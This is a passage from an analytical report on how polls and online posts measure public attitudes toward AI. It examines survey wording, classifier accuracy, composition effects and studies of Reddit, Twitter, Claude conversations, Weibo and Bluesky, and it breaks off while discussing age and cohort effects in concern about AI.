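In Rainie and Anderson's May 2026 poll, 69% said AI would weaken human bonds (33% a lot, 36% somewhat). A footer on each page of the report describes it as a survey of adult users of large language models. If that were right, the poll would have left out everyone who avoids AI.

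The footer seems to be wrong about the figures for all adults. The main text describes a nationally representative survey of 1,505 adults, of whom 1,163 used language models. It also reports that 65% of adults had used one in the past week, which could not come from a sample of users alone. Users made up 77% of respondents because the center oversampled them to report their answers in more detail. A combined figure would need weighting to correct for this.

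That leaves only 342 non-users to represent about a third of the country. A percentage for a group that size has a margin of error of about five points, even before weighting. The figures for all adults are sound enough, but a comparison between users and non-users would be rough.

### What forced choice adds

The same poll asked respondents to choose between two statements about AI and purpose. In the results, 64% chose the statement that AI will undermine purpose "by replacing human beings in most tasks", and 36% chose the statement that AI will allow us to find greater purpose "by freeing human beings from most routine tasks". The published result shows nobody as undecided.

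Each statement also contains a prediction about work. Someone who expects AI to do only routine tasks, but thinks people will be bored without those tasks, agrees with half of each. Someone who expects AI to have little effect on meaning agrees with neither. Losing "most tasks" also sounds more drastic than being free of "most routine tasks".

When the center asked about identity, meaning and purpose in 2025, 42% expected more negative change, 9% expected more positive change, and the other 49% expected an equal mix, expected little change or did not know. If nobody's opinion changed in the following ten months, people making up 22 of those 49 points chose the pessimistic statement when they had to pick one, and the other 27 points chose the optimistic one. This comparison is rough, because the wording differed and opinions may have changed, but it shows that the 64% who chose the pessimistic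 statement can include many people without firm views.

Forced choice can also make a slight preference look strong. *Artificial minds and real beliefs*, a 2025 thesis by Jacobs, reports experiments in which people preferred human art to AI art more strongly when they had to choose between the two than when they gave each a numerical rating. If every visitor to a gallery rated a human's painting 6.1 out of 10 and a machine's 6.0, a forced choice would show a 100% preference for the human's painting.

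Forced choice is still useful because it avoids agreement bias and shows which way people lean when they have to decide, as they do in an election, but it doesn't show how strongly they lean. A follow-up question about how sure people are would solve most of the problem.

### Does a poll about "people" show how respondents see themselves?

Pew's creativity question and all 12 of the Elon center's questions are about people in general, so pessimistic respondents may be thinking mainly of others.

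As with AI's overall effects, people are much more positive about its effects on themselves than on others. Among the language-model users in Rainie and Anderson's poll, 45% said that AI had improved their creativity and 8% said that it had worsened it. The figures were 42% and 8% for critical thinking, 37% and 7% for self-confidence, and 18% and 9% for social skills. But 55% of adults in the poll were not confident that other people would keep their ability to think critically, and 15% were confident.

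Both sets of answers can be accurate. Users described what had happened to them so far, while the question about other people concerned the future. People who had found AI harmful may also have stopped using it, and so would not be among the users. But people are poor judges of their own thinking, and someone whose critical thinking has declined may be less able to notice, so the 8% could well be too low.

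A poll about "people" is therefore a poor guide to how respondents see themselves. The experiment with ChatGPT's answers also suggests this, since participants who read them thought more highly of their own minds but less highly of human uniqueness.

Verasight's *Nearly half doubt a sense of purpose found with AI* (2026) reports a March poll of 1,000 Americans on whether a sense of purpose they had used AI to help clarify would still feel like their own. Twenty-two percent agreed that it would, 45% disagreed and 33% were neutral. The question measures ownership, not whether people feel that human uniqueness is under threat, because a person could disagree for the same reason that they would reject a purpose chosen by another person.

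A pollster could measure distinctiveness threat directly by adapting Ferrari and colleagues' items to chatbots and adding one about whether the blurred line between humans and machines bothers the respondent. Half of the sample could answer about humans in general and half about themselves. Comparing the two halves would show how far people who think AI makes humanity less special also feel less special themselves.

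## How opinion is read from online posts

Pollsters seldom ask whether AI has made people's skills worth less or humans less special, but people write about both online. How researchers choose a platform and collect, label and count the posts can change the result as much as the wording of a poll question can.

Studies of online posts can include only people who post on the platform being studied. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) analyses 137,154 posts from the ChatGPT forum on the discussion site Reddit, and notes that Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated. People who post on the forum imperfectly represent even ChatGPT's users, most of whom never post there.

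Researchers can collect everything in a forum, search for keywords or follow particular accounts. Keyword searches miss a lot. A translator who writes "my agency only sends me drafts to fix now" is complaining about AI without naming it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sampled 382 posts from communities for and against AI, and a strict keyword rule would have kept only 113 of them.

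### Tone is not opinion

Sentiment is the emotional tone of a text, and stance is whether its author is for, against or neutral towards a named target. This invented post has a sad sentiment but a favourable stance towards AI: "My father died before we finished recording his stories. ChatGPT turned our notes into a book, and I cry whenever I open it." A program that measured only sentiment would probably count the post as negative.

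A post can also be cheerful in tone but opposed to its target. *Stance Detection* (2023), a guide to classifying political beliefs, gives the example "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!" In *Assessing Sentiment of the Expressed Stance on Social Media*, Aldayel and Magdy (2019) compared sentiment and stance in posts about four topics and in a standard test set, and found that the two did not align closely enough for one to replace the other.

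Many posts have no obvious tone. *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026) notes that neutral posts dominate political collections even when they come from activists, because much of what activists post is news. Someone who posts ten dry reports a week about AI layoffs probably has an opinion about AI, though a sentiment program would find little emotion in them.

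Stance is harder to label because the text may not mention the target. *Sentiment Analysis* (2020), a survey of the field, describes a post attacking Mitt Romney whose author probably favoured Barack Obama, though a person can dislike both. Similarly, a complaint about a doctor who never listens might come from someone who prefers asking a chatbot, or from someone who wants a better doctor.

### Checking the labels

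Few teams can read millions of posts, so researchers use a classifier, a program that labels each post. To check it, people label a sample of the same posts. Suppose they read 100 posts and decide that 20 are against AI. The classifier labels 25 as against AI, including 15 of those 20.

Precision is the share of the classifier's "against" labels that are right, which is 15/25, or 0.60. Recall is the share of the real "against" posts that it found, which is 15/20, or 0.75. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.67. The classifier wrongly flagged ten of the 100 posts and missed five, so its accuracy is 85%. That figure overstates how well it detects opposition to AI, since a program that never labelled a post as against AI would be 80% accurate.

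Even with a high F1, the estimated share of posts against AI can be wrong. The table compares this classifier, A, with two that find the same 15 posts but wrongly flag fewer others. The true share is 20%.

| Classifier | Posts labelled "against" | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 | Estimated share against AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 15 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 25% |
| B | 20 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 20% |
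| C | 15 | 15 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 15% |

C has the best F1 but underestimates opposition by a quarter. B gets the share exactly right because its five false alarms cancel out its five misses. *Not in My Backyard* (2025), a study of online bias against homeless people, therefore reports both F1 and the gap between the classifier's share and the human one.

Many researchers now use language models to classify texts. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) examines whether these models label texts in socially desirable ways, and concludes that their biases materially distort estimated shares. It recommends treating the model as part of the measuring instrument, which seems especially wise when the opinions being labelled are about language models.

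### When the average moves and nobody changes their mind

An average can change because different people are being counted, even if nobody has changed their mind. This is called a composition effect. Suppose 100 people post about a new AI tool in its first week, and 60 of them are positive. Later, another 100 people join in, and 30 of them are positive. If everyone now posts once, 90 of the 200 posts are positive, so the positive share has fallen from 60% to 45%.

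The share of positive posts also depends on how often each person posts. If each newcomer posts three times and each early poster once, 150 of the 400 posts are positive, or 37.5%. If the early posters then leave, the share falls to 30%. A researcher who saw only the averages might report a sharp drop in enthusiasm. To find out whether anyone's opinion has changed, the researcher has to compare posts by the same people at different times.

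Pollsters limit this problem by weighting each sample to match the same population. Researchers who study posts usually can't, because they don't know enough about who is posting.

### Twitter after ChatGPT's launch

Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025), in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that discussion of ChatGPT on Twitter became more critical because the mix of people posting changed. They collected 3.8 million tweets that mentioned ChatGPT, written by 1.6 million users between its launch on 30 November 2022 and 1 February 2023. They first tried ready-made sentiment programs, which agreed poorly with human labels, and then had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini label each tweet's stance. It labelled 51% as neutral and 31% as positive, leaving about 18% negative.

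One of the researchers checked 500 of these labels and agreed with 87% of them. The F1 score was between 0.85 and 0.87 for each of the three labels. These are good results, but at that rate about half a million of the tweets have a wrong label, though some of the errors will cancel out. When three members of the team each labelled the same 500 tweets, they didn't fully agree either. Their agreement was 0.67, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

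Under the model's instructions, a tweet also counted as negative if it showed "concerns towards ChatGPT and its impact". A programmer's tweet that ChatGPT was brilliant and would put him out of work could therefore be labeled negative. The negative label covers general concern, expectation of job loss and other attitudes, so it doesn't show which of these a critical user held.

The researchers used the model to infer users' jobs from their profiles, which worked for about 494,000 people. They then looked up the levels of writing, programming and mathematics each job requires in O\*NET, a US government database of occupations. For each skill, the table shows the differences associated with one extra point on O\*NET's scale, after allowing for the other two skills and for country.

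| Skill the job requires | Rate of joining the discussion at any given time | Odds of a positive rather than neutral tweet | Odds of a negative rather than neutral tweet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 3% lower | 10% lower | No clear difference |
| Programming | 10% higher | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Mathematics | No clear difference | 9% higher | 6% lower |

People whose jobs involve more writing were less enthusiastic, but not clearly more hostile. In the detailed results, programming skill predicted only earlier posting, and mathematical skill predicted only a more positive stance, although the paper's summary describes technical workers as both posting earlier and being more positive.

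These differences are also small. About 37% of the positive or neutral tweets were positive. Odds 10% lower would reduce that to about 35%, and one point is a large difference in writing level, since most of the users' jobs differed by less. With hundreds of thousands of tweets, even small differences are statistically significant.

On 10 December 2022, less than two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, a Twitter user described publishing a children's book made with ChatGPT and other AI tools. Writers, editors and art directors responded with many negative tweets about ethics, artistic integrity and the devaluation of creative work. They expressed this concern about skill devaluation without a pollster's prompting.

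The evidence for the composition effect is that people who started tweeting about ChatGPT later were less positive. Rauchfleisch and colleagues scored each tweet −1, 0 or 1 and averaged the scores for each user. The average was about 0.001 lower for every day a person had waited before first tweeting about ChatGPT, which adds up to about 0.06 over the two months. That is about half the average tweet's score of 0.12.

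This shows that later joiners were less positive, but it doesn't show that early users kept their opinions. Someone who loved ChatGPT in December and hated it in January would have a middling average, which would hide the change. Comparing early users' December tweets with their own January tweets would test this directly.

Changes in who was posting also didn't push the discussion in the same direction for every group. People in more individualistic countries joined earlier and were more negative, so later users from other countries should have made the discussion more positive. Writers joined at nearly the same rate as everyone else, so their late arrival can explain only a little of the change. New users probably did make the discussion more critical, but the study doesn't show how much of the change came from people changing their minds.

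### One debate collected three ways

Bose (2026), in *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X*, asked whether optimistic posts about AI and work get more attention than posts about job losses. Bose measured attention by adding up likes, retweets and quotes, counting a retweet twice and a quote one and a half times. All the posts come from one week in May 2026.

Bose first searched X for phrases such as "AI productivity gains" and "AI took my job". Among the 392 posts with any engagement, the optimistic ones had an average engagement score of 60 and the ones about job losses 55, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The median was slightly higher for posts about job losses, at 3 against 1.75.

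Bose then chose 20 well-known accounts. Ten belonged to people who tend to stress AI's benefits, including the chief executives of OpenAI and Google, and ten to journalists, critics and others who tend to stress its harms to workers. The sample contained 96 tweets, and the optimistic ones received 3.12 times as much attention on average.

Bose concludes that keyword searches are too noisy for this question because they pick up spam, jokes and news. That is partly right, but the two methods also measure different groups, since the search covered posts by anyone who used certain phrases and the list covered famous people. An ordinary worker's post about losing a job may get as much attention as an ordinary optimist's, even if Google's chief executive gets far more.

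The account result is also weaker than a list of 20 accounts suggests, because several of them supplied no tweets. The paper reports an average of exactly 725,000 followers for the accounts that posted the tweets about job losses. It gives the same number for the journalist Trung Phan, who has the largest following of the ten in that group, so all 35 tweets must be Phan's. The paper also names only OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google's Sundar Pichai as optimists with more than 300,000 followers in the data, although all ten optimists on its list have more than that. The threefold difference therefore compares two famous executives with one journalist.

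On average, Altman and Pichai's tweets came from accounts with 9.3 times as many followers as Phan's. Bose adjusted for this by dividing each score by the logarithm of the follower count, after which Altman and Pichai's tweets still scored 2.69 times as high. This adjustment is mild because logarithms shrink large differences. Dividing by the follower count itself makes Phan's scores about three times higher than theirs. Large accounts normally get less engagement per follower, so the fairest adjustment is probably between the two. When Bose controlled for followers in a regression, the difference was no longer statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.056).

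The result didn't appear on Reddit. Bose compared 647 posts from ten forums, five about AI, such as r/OpenAI, and five about work, such as r/layoffs, and found a ratio of 0.98. Reddit may differ from X because people there mostly vote on posts within a forum instead of following famous accounts. There may also never have been a general difference to replicate. A fifth of the 96 tweets were retweets of other people's words. The study is useful mainly for showing that the way researchers collect posts can decide what they find.

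### Conversations with a chatbot

People also write about AI and work in private conversations with AI products. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study, analysed 249,834 conversations from two weeks in April and May 2026 on the website of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Anthropic supplied the data. To protect users' privacy, Anthropic's software labelled the conversations, and the researchers saw only grouped results.

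Only 17,004 of the conversations, or 6.8%, touched on AI's effects on work. The software rated how optimistic the user seemed in each.

| Rating | Share of these conversations |
|---|---|
| Highly pessimistic | 0.4% |
| Moderately pessimistic | 1.8% |
| Neutral or mixed | 34.6% |
| Moderately optimistic | 45.0% |
| Highly optimistic | 18.3% |

Optimistic conversations with Claude outnumbered pessimistic ones by nearly 30 to one, while in Pew's June poll 71% of US adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs and 5% expected more. The difference is probably mainly due to selection. People who refuse to use AI, or who tried it and hated it, don't appear in Claude's records. Users also come to get something done, so someone afraid of losing their job may ask for help with a CV and never mention the fear.

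The ratings may lean towards optimism. The software chose conversations in which users discussed, asked about or gave opinions on AI and work, then judged them partly by tone. A consultant who asked for a cheerful presentation on how AI will help accountants could be rated an optimist, whatever their own view. Politeness towards the chatbot is less likely to explain the optimistic ratings, since the study rated 81.5% of all conversations as blunt.

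Shao and colleagues did little checking of the labels. For each characteristic, they compared human and machine labels on ten conversations from a public collection. The machine was right 56% of the time at first, so they rewrote the instructions until it got everything right on those same conversations. Even on ten new conversations, a labeller that is right only 74% of the time would get a perfect score about once in 20 attempts. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking any labels against the real Claude conversations. The finding that 63% seemed optimistic is best read as a rough description of how Claude's users talk when work comes up.

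Private conversations do avoid one problem with public posts, because users aren't writing for an audience.

### What posts add to polls

Posts show people's reasons better than polls do. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?*, used a language model to identify themes in Reddit posts about AI's economic effects and in chatbot interviews with 1,058 US adults. The method found many of the themes in published policy reports, as well as concerns that were specific to one community or had only just emerged.

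Posts also record people's own words and when they wrote them. Pew has no figures for the months between December 2022 and August 2023, when general concern jumped. Posts from those months have exact dates, so they can show when people started to write about faked images or lost commissions, but not when public opinion shifted.

Online posts alone can't show what share of people hold an opinion, because nobody knows how many people shared it and wrote nothing. Suppose 500 people like AI and 500 dislike it, and 2% of the first group post about it, compared with 10% of the second. There would be ten favourable posts and 50 hostile ones, so 83% of the posts would be against AI in a population that is evenly split. Collecting more posts would reduce random error but not this bias.

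Weighting could correct this bias only if researchers knew who the posters were and how often people like them stay silent. Rauchfleisch and colleagues could identify a country for 45% of their users and an occupation for 31%. They argue that Twitter's bias was an advantage because they wanted to study people with a stake in the technology. That is reasonable, as long as readers don't assume that 31% of the public is positive because 31% of the tweets were.

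Researchers can also combine surveys and online posts. They could collect translators' and illustrators' posts about falling rates, then use the same words in survey questions for a probability panel. The posts would reveal a complaint that pollsters have mostly not asked about, and the panel would show how many people share it.

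## How online communities differ

An online community is a group of people who share a space on the internet for a particular purpose, under rules that moderators enforce. Reddit calls its communities subreddits, such as r/nursing, where nurses talk about their work, and r/antiai, where people who oppose AI discuss it.

Online communities are rarely representative of the public. Most people who join r/antiai already oppose AI, and those who change their minds will probably leave. Moderators also influence who stays. Zhang and colleagues describe an anti-AI subreddit whose moderators announced in 2023 that they were banning pro-AI users by hand because the bots that normally did so were down. In 2026, someone in a pro-AI subreddit asked why it didn't use a bot to ban members of anti-AI subreddits.

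People who share an interest don't all agree either. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined about 113,000 conversations in 80 creative subreddits between April 2022 and February 2025. It found that people mostly discussed how to use AI tools effectively, despite artists' reputation for hating AI. Discussion of ethics surged only around high-profile events. However, some of the subreddits were for AI art, and the researchers searched for AI-related keywords, so the data leaves out artists who don't mention AI.

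### Communities for and against AI

In a study from November 2026, Zhang and colleagues measured how hostile people are in communities that exist to argue about AI. They read the name, description and 20 randomly chosen posts of each of 74 candidate subreddits. A subreddit qualified if its name or description showed that it supported, opposed or regularly debated AI. If that was unclear, at least 11 of the 20 posts had to be about supporting, opposing or debating AI.

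This gave 21 subreddits. The researchers used the 20 posts to sort them into 15 anti-AI, four pro-AI and two mixed communities. For comparison, they added four large subreddits about AI in general, including r/ChatGPT and r/OpenAI. They collected all 931,640 posts in the 25 subreddits from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to mid-June 2026. About 336,000 remained after they removed deleted posts and those with little or no text.

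They counted a post as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. Strong criticism of AI or of a company didn't count unless it was insulting. Three researchers labelled 766 posts by hand, and the language model whose labels best matched theirs did the rest. In the communities devoted to the conflict, 30.0% of posts were toxic, compared with 4.4% in the general ones.

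| Type of community | Subreddits | Toxic posts | Whom the toxic posts attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-AI | 4 | 35.6% | 67% attack people who oppose AI |
| Anti-AI | 15 | 29.1% | 47% attack people who support AI |
| Mixed | 2 | 24.7% | About 40% attack each side |
| General | 4 | 4.4% | 68% attack AI systems and companies |

The pro-AI communities had the highest share of toxic posts, but individual subreddits vary so much that the differences between the pro-AI, anti-AI and mixed communities could be due to chance. The evidence for a gap between these three groups and the general communities is much stronger. When each subreddit counts equally, the share of toxic posts is still 26.3% in the three groups, compared with 4.4% in the general communities.

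Multiplying the columns shows that about 24% of all posts in pro-AI communities attack people who oppose AI, and about 14% of posts in anti-AI communities attack people who support it. The anti-AI figure comes mostly from the three largest subreddits. Toxic posts in smaller ones, such as r/aislop, mainly attack AI systems and companies.

A post can oppose AI without being toxic. A translator who writes that AI has ruined her profession and that governments should restrict it is firmly opposed but not toxic. Someone who calls her a fool for saying so is toxic and in favour of AI. About 70% of posts in the anti-AI communities were not toxic, though most members presumably oppose AI. A change in the share of toxic posts would therefore show that people had become ruder or politer, but opposition to AI might not have changed.

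The figures also depend on moderation, because the researchers could not label posts that moderators had already deleted. If moderators remove the worst insults, the study undercounts the toxic posts people write, and a hostile community with strict moderators could look polite.

The number of posts about the conflict has grown much faster than the share that are toxic. The communities devoted to it had 124 usable posts in January 2023 and 4,712 in January 2026. The toxic share rose from 24% in 2023 to 30% in 2024 and has stayed at about that level. In March 2025, OpenAI released a new image generator, and users made many pictures in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli. The number of posts rose by 141%, but the toxic share stayed between 28% and 32% from February to April, so the newcomers seem to have been about as toxic as the people already there.

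### What the slang shows

People in these arguments have developed their own vocabulary. "Slop" is low-quality content made with AI, usually in large amounts. Merriam-Webster chose it as its word of the year for 2025. "Clanker" is an insult for a robot or AI system. An "AI bro" is someone who promotes AI, and a "cogsucker" is someone attached to a chatbot.

The words these communities use for people show the most about group identity. Social identity theory, which Ferrari and colleagues applied to robots, fits these insults well. Calling someone an "AI bro" puts them in a rival group and shows other readers which side the writer is on. Some communities, such as the subreddit r/ShitAIBrosSay, take their names from their opponents and depend on them for topics to discuss.

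"Clanker" is harder to interpret. It works like an ethnic slur, so using it draws a line between humans and machines. Some people who use it may feel that AI threatens what makes humans special. But the joke depends on treating robots as a people who can be insulted. In r/clankers, 84% of the toxic posts attack AI systems, and probably not all of their authors are upset.

"Slop" is the weakest clue to whether someone is for or against AI, because it criticises what AI produces. People who use AI every day can also dislike bad AI writing, and may have to read more of it than anyone else.

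### What artists and developers fear losing

People use art communities to show one another what they have made, and an AI image raises doubt about whether the poster made it. *Examining the Prevalence and Dynamics of AI-Generated Media in Art Subreddits* (Matatov, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2024) covered 57 art communities on Reddit up to the end of 2023. Of these, 24 banned AI images and 33 had no rule about them. None explicitly allowed them, but the researchers had left out r/aiArt, which exists for such images.

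AI images were rare. Even in 2022 and 2023, fewer than 0.5% of image posts were described as AI-made by the poster or suspected of it by a commenter. Posts by people who admitted using AI peaked in August 2022. Accusations rose at about the same time but stayed high for longer. They also became more negative, especially in communities without a rule about AI. The study could not establish whether the accusations were true, so some members may have had to defend pictures they had drawn themselves.

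Bans on AI images seem to affect who stays. In the communities that banned them, 8.6% of newcomers whose first post was an admitted AI image posted again after at least a month, compared with 23.5% of all newcomers. In the communities without a rule, the figures were 17.8% and 18.7%. If people who like AI leave, the community becomes more critical of it even if no one changes their mind.

The researchers checked each community's rules when they did the study, not when people posted, which weakens the comparison. Some communities may have banned AI images only after arguments about them, so hostile members may have driven out newcomers before any rule existed. The data also come from a time when AI images were much easier to recognise.

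Software developers mostly worry about other people's use of AI. For *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), Baltes, Cheong and Treude analysed 1,154 posts from Reddit and Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The main complaint about workload was that AI lets people produce code in minutes that a colleague then spends hours checking. One team of six reviewers reported receiving 30 proposed changes a day. Another reviewer described feeling like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code".

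Some developers also grieved for their craft. One asked what use it was to save an hour of writing code, which they enjoyed, only to spend it cleaning up after a machine. Another had loved technology and was "coming to loathe it". But developers more often discussed why people produce slop, such as pressure from managers and rewards for quantity (26% of the posts that fitted any theme), what AI tools do badly (23%) and how to limit the damage (23%).

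Few of these complaints are about skill devaluation. One developer even expected huge demand for people who could clean up the mess and offered to help "for a good price".

The researchers found these posts by searching for the exact phrase "AI slop", and they left out one discussion about using AI successfully. The results show what critical developers complain about, but can't show how many developers are critical. The results also date from 2025, and coding tools have improved a great deal since. One person who complained that AI would severely damage software quality described themselves as "actually pro-AI".

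### What teachers and students fear losing

Students and teachers write much more about their own prospects than about jobs in general. In *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students*, Yüce, Dai and colleagues (2026) analysed 253,222 posts and comments about AI from 26 education subreddits, written between November 2022 and April 2026. A program grouped the texts into 17 themes by the words they contained.

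Posters' anxiety about their own careers, including questions about which degrees are safe from AI, made up 10.2% of the discussion. The fear that AI will replace whole professions made up only 0.9%. Posts on personal careers received an average of 21 comments, compared with eight for posts on job displacement.

Polls show the opposite pattern, with far more people expecting job losses in the country than fearing for their own job. But how often people discuss a belief is a poor measure of how many hold it. A student choosing between law and nursing has a reason to ask strangers for advice, while someone who expects the country to lose jobs over 20 years does not. Many students also have no job yet, so their career worries are not personal job insecurity in the strict sense.

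Communities within education differ widely too. Career anxiety made up 32% of the AI discussion in r/nursing and 31% in r/medicalschool, but 18% in r/LawSchool. Many of the nurses and medical students expected AI to take over part of their work. One commenter thought AI would do the easy tasks and leave humans the delicate and stressful ones. Others were skeptical, such as a nurse who doubted that a department unable to replace a nine-year-old computer would buy AI.

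In r/Professors, the largest theme was dealing with students who cheat (22%). In r/College and r/UniUK, it was AI detectors and false accusations (22% and 24%). Teaching staff wrote 82% of the discussion about whether AI stops students from learning to think. A professor might therefore fear that a degree will no longer prove anything, while a student might fear losing a degree because of a faulty detector. Only 17% of the threads included both teachers and students, and about a third of those were about detection or punishment.

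These percentages are rough. When two people checked a sample of the program's labels, they chose the same theme for only 43% of the texts. Many disagreements were between similar themes, such as detecting cheating and punishing it. Such errors could change the 10.2% and 0.9% figures considerably, but they probably don't explain the elevenfold difference between them.

### Trust and distrust in general AI forums

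Members of general AI forums mostly want to use the technology, and their complaints are usually about how well it works. For *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?*, Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues (2025) studied about 230,000 posts from 39 subreddits about AI and related technology, written between November 2022 and June 2025. They defined trust as willingness to rely on AI with positive expectations, and distrust as active suspicion and negative expectations.

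A language model labelled 31% of the posts as expressing trust, 26% as expressing distrust, 1% as both and 41% as neither. Trust was slightly more common than distrust for most of the period. Trust rose in mid-2023, after the release of the language models GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, and distrust spiked around an OpenAI developer event late that year.

Distrust in this sense is very different from opposing AI. One example in the paper is a complaint that GPT-4 has started to ignore instructions, which is what a disappointed customer would write. The model labelled AI as unreliable in nearly nine in ten distrustful posts and as malevolent in about one in six. People who trust AI may still worry about jobs. One trusting post praises ChatGPT for making physics easier and asks, "Did I just make my teacher's job obsolete?"

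The researchers also had a model infer what kind of person wrote each post. Software developers, academics and business leaders expressed more trust than distrust, while posts by the general public and by people concerned with AI ethics leaned towards distrust. Developers looking for ways to use AI tools may be more likely to join forums about them than developers who distrust the tools, which could partly explain the developers' result.

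### Evidence from China, Mastodon and Bluesky

Most of this research covers English-language Reddit, and people elsewhere may write differently. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (Lai, Ran and colleagues, 2026) is a study of Weibo, a Chinese site similar to X. The researchers collected 595,403 posts about generative AI from January 2023 to September 2024, then used language models to find the roughly 150,000 about AI's effects on society and label each one's topic and stance.

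Work and productivity was the largest topic, at 37% of these posts, and most posts about it were neutral. On misinformation and deepfakes, 83% of posts were negative. The work topic included every kind of industrial use of AI, and a news item about a factory robot would count as neutral even if it frightened the person who shared it, so the neutral posts don't show that Chinese users are calm about losing their jobs.

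The topics people posted about changed over time, but attitudes toward them hardly did. The share of posts about work fell by about eight percentage points, while the share about education rose by nearly seven and the share about emotional interaction with AI rose by four. After the researchers adjusted for changes in topic and in the search terms used to find the posts, the share of negative posts rose by only 0.3 points, well within the margin of error. Weibo as a whole could therefore have become more negative about AI when a deepfake scandal broke in August 2024 without anyone changing their mind. This is a composition effect like the one on Twitter, but it comes from a change in what people discuss.

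Weibo is for a general audience, while Mastodon and Bluesky attract people who want more control over social media than large companies usually give them. Mastodon consists of independent servers that set their own rules, and Bluesky lets users choose who filters and moderates what they see. Early in 2026, Bluesky's developers released Attie, an AI tool that helps users build their own feeds. Within days, its account was the second most blocked on the site. News reports said this was because Bluesky's users opposed AI.

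Mahinpei, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues interviewed 20 Mastodon and Bluesky users between June and August 2026 for *Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This* (2026) and found more complicated views. They asked about seven uses of AI, such as correcting a post's grammar, generating an image or summarising a feed. Most answers depended on the details. The same person might accept AI for shortening an announcement but reject it for shortening a heartfelt message. Some people who disliked AI posts welcomed AI translation, or AI descriptions of images for people who can't see them.

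Several participants became less hostile to AI as they talked. One started from "AI bad!" and said their view had definitely changed. Another concluded that they were "not as anti-AI as I might have thought". A third had worried that summaries would separate writers from their readers, but reconsidered after thinking about how useful summaries could be for understanding a sudden trend. Others kept their positions. One had only become clearer about where they felt comfortable, and another said their basic stance was much the same.

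Twenty volunteers can't show how common such softening is, and some may have moderated their views out of politeness to the interviewer. The questions were also about features of social media, where little is at stake for most people. Someone who comes to accept AI summaries may be as worried as before about losing commissions. Still, the interviews are a good reason not to treat blocking an account as proof that someone opposes all AI. Some people may have blocked Attie because they thought a feed tool didn't need AI, or because it relied on a large company's model.

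### Are AI's online critics a loud minority?

The evidence that few people are as hostile to AI as its loud online critics is much stronger than the evidence that few people share those critics' concerns.

In the 25 subreddits that Zhang and colleagues studied, 11% of the 175,246 people who posted wrote at least one toxic post. Most people posted in the general communities, so the share among people who posted in the conflict communities was probably higher. Among people who posted once, 8% wrote a toxic post, compared with 41% of those who posted six to 20 times and 64% of those who posted 21 to 100 times.

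Frequent posters have more chances to be rude, so this rise doesn't show that they are ruder. If every post had an 8% chance of being toxic, about 39% of people with six posts and 83% of people with 21 posts would have written at least one toxic post. The rise in the study is no steeper than that.

The hostility is spread across many people. Of the roughly 20,000 people who wrote a toxic post, nearly half posted only once, and those people account for about 31% of all toxic posts. However, the study did not cover comments, where a few people could be much more active.

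Angry discussions are also easier to notice. Yüce and colleagues found that the more negative a theme was, the more comments its posts tended to attract. Short emotional reactions to AI in the classroom averaged 37.5 comments per post, while comparisons of AI tools averaged 4.7. Someone who reads only the busiest threads would overestimate how angry teachers are.

Polls also suggest that only a minority of people feel strongly about AI. In the October survey that ABC News reported, 17% of US adults called it "extremely bad" for society.

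The polls give much less support to the idea that few people share the critics' concerns. In all the probability surveys that Roser compared, negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones. Online, pro-AI communities are at least as toxic as anti-AI ones, and posts in general AI forums express slightly more trust than distrust. Someone who judged public opinion from those forums would overestimate how favourably Americans view AI.

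The polls don't show that most people agree with everything in r/antiai either. Someone can be more concerned than excited about AI and still use a chatbot every day, as many Americans do, and may have no objection to AI art. Concern about AI is common, but far fewer people may want to stop others from using it, which polls on general concern don't measure.

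## Differences by age, gender, politics, occupation and country

Pew's figure for general concern about AI among US adults was 52% in both August 2023 and June 2026. But McClain and Park report that over those three years, concern rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64.

| Age group | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
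| 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

People under 30 make up roughly 20% of American adults, so their 13-point rise added about 2.6 points to the national figure. People aged 50 to 64 make up roughly 24%, and their 12-point fall lowered it by about 2.9 points. The other two groups together added about half a point.

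### Age, period and cohort

An age effect comes from getting older. People might grow warier of new technology as they age. A period effect comes from events that reach everyone at about the same time, such as the release of ChatGPT. A cohort effect comes from being born at a particular time and stays with people as they age. Someone who finished school when chatbots first became able to write essays may always think about AI differently from people born earlier or later.

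The effects of age, survey year and birth year are hard to separate because a person's age is the survey year minus their birth year. If 25-year-olds are unusually worried in 2026, the reason might be that they are 25, that it is 2026 or that they were born in 2001. A single survey can't show which, but Pew's six surveys rule out some explanations.

Between 2022 and 2023, concern about AI rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group. This was a period effect, meaning a change that affected all ages at once, because people aged by less than a year and hardly anyone joined or left each group.

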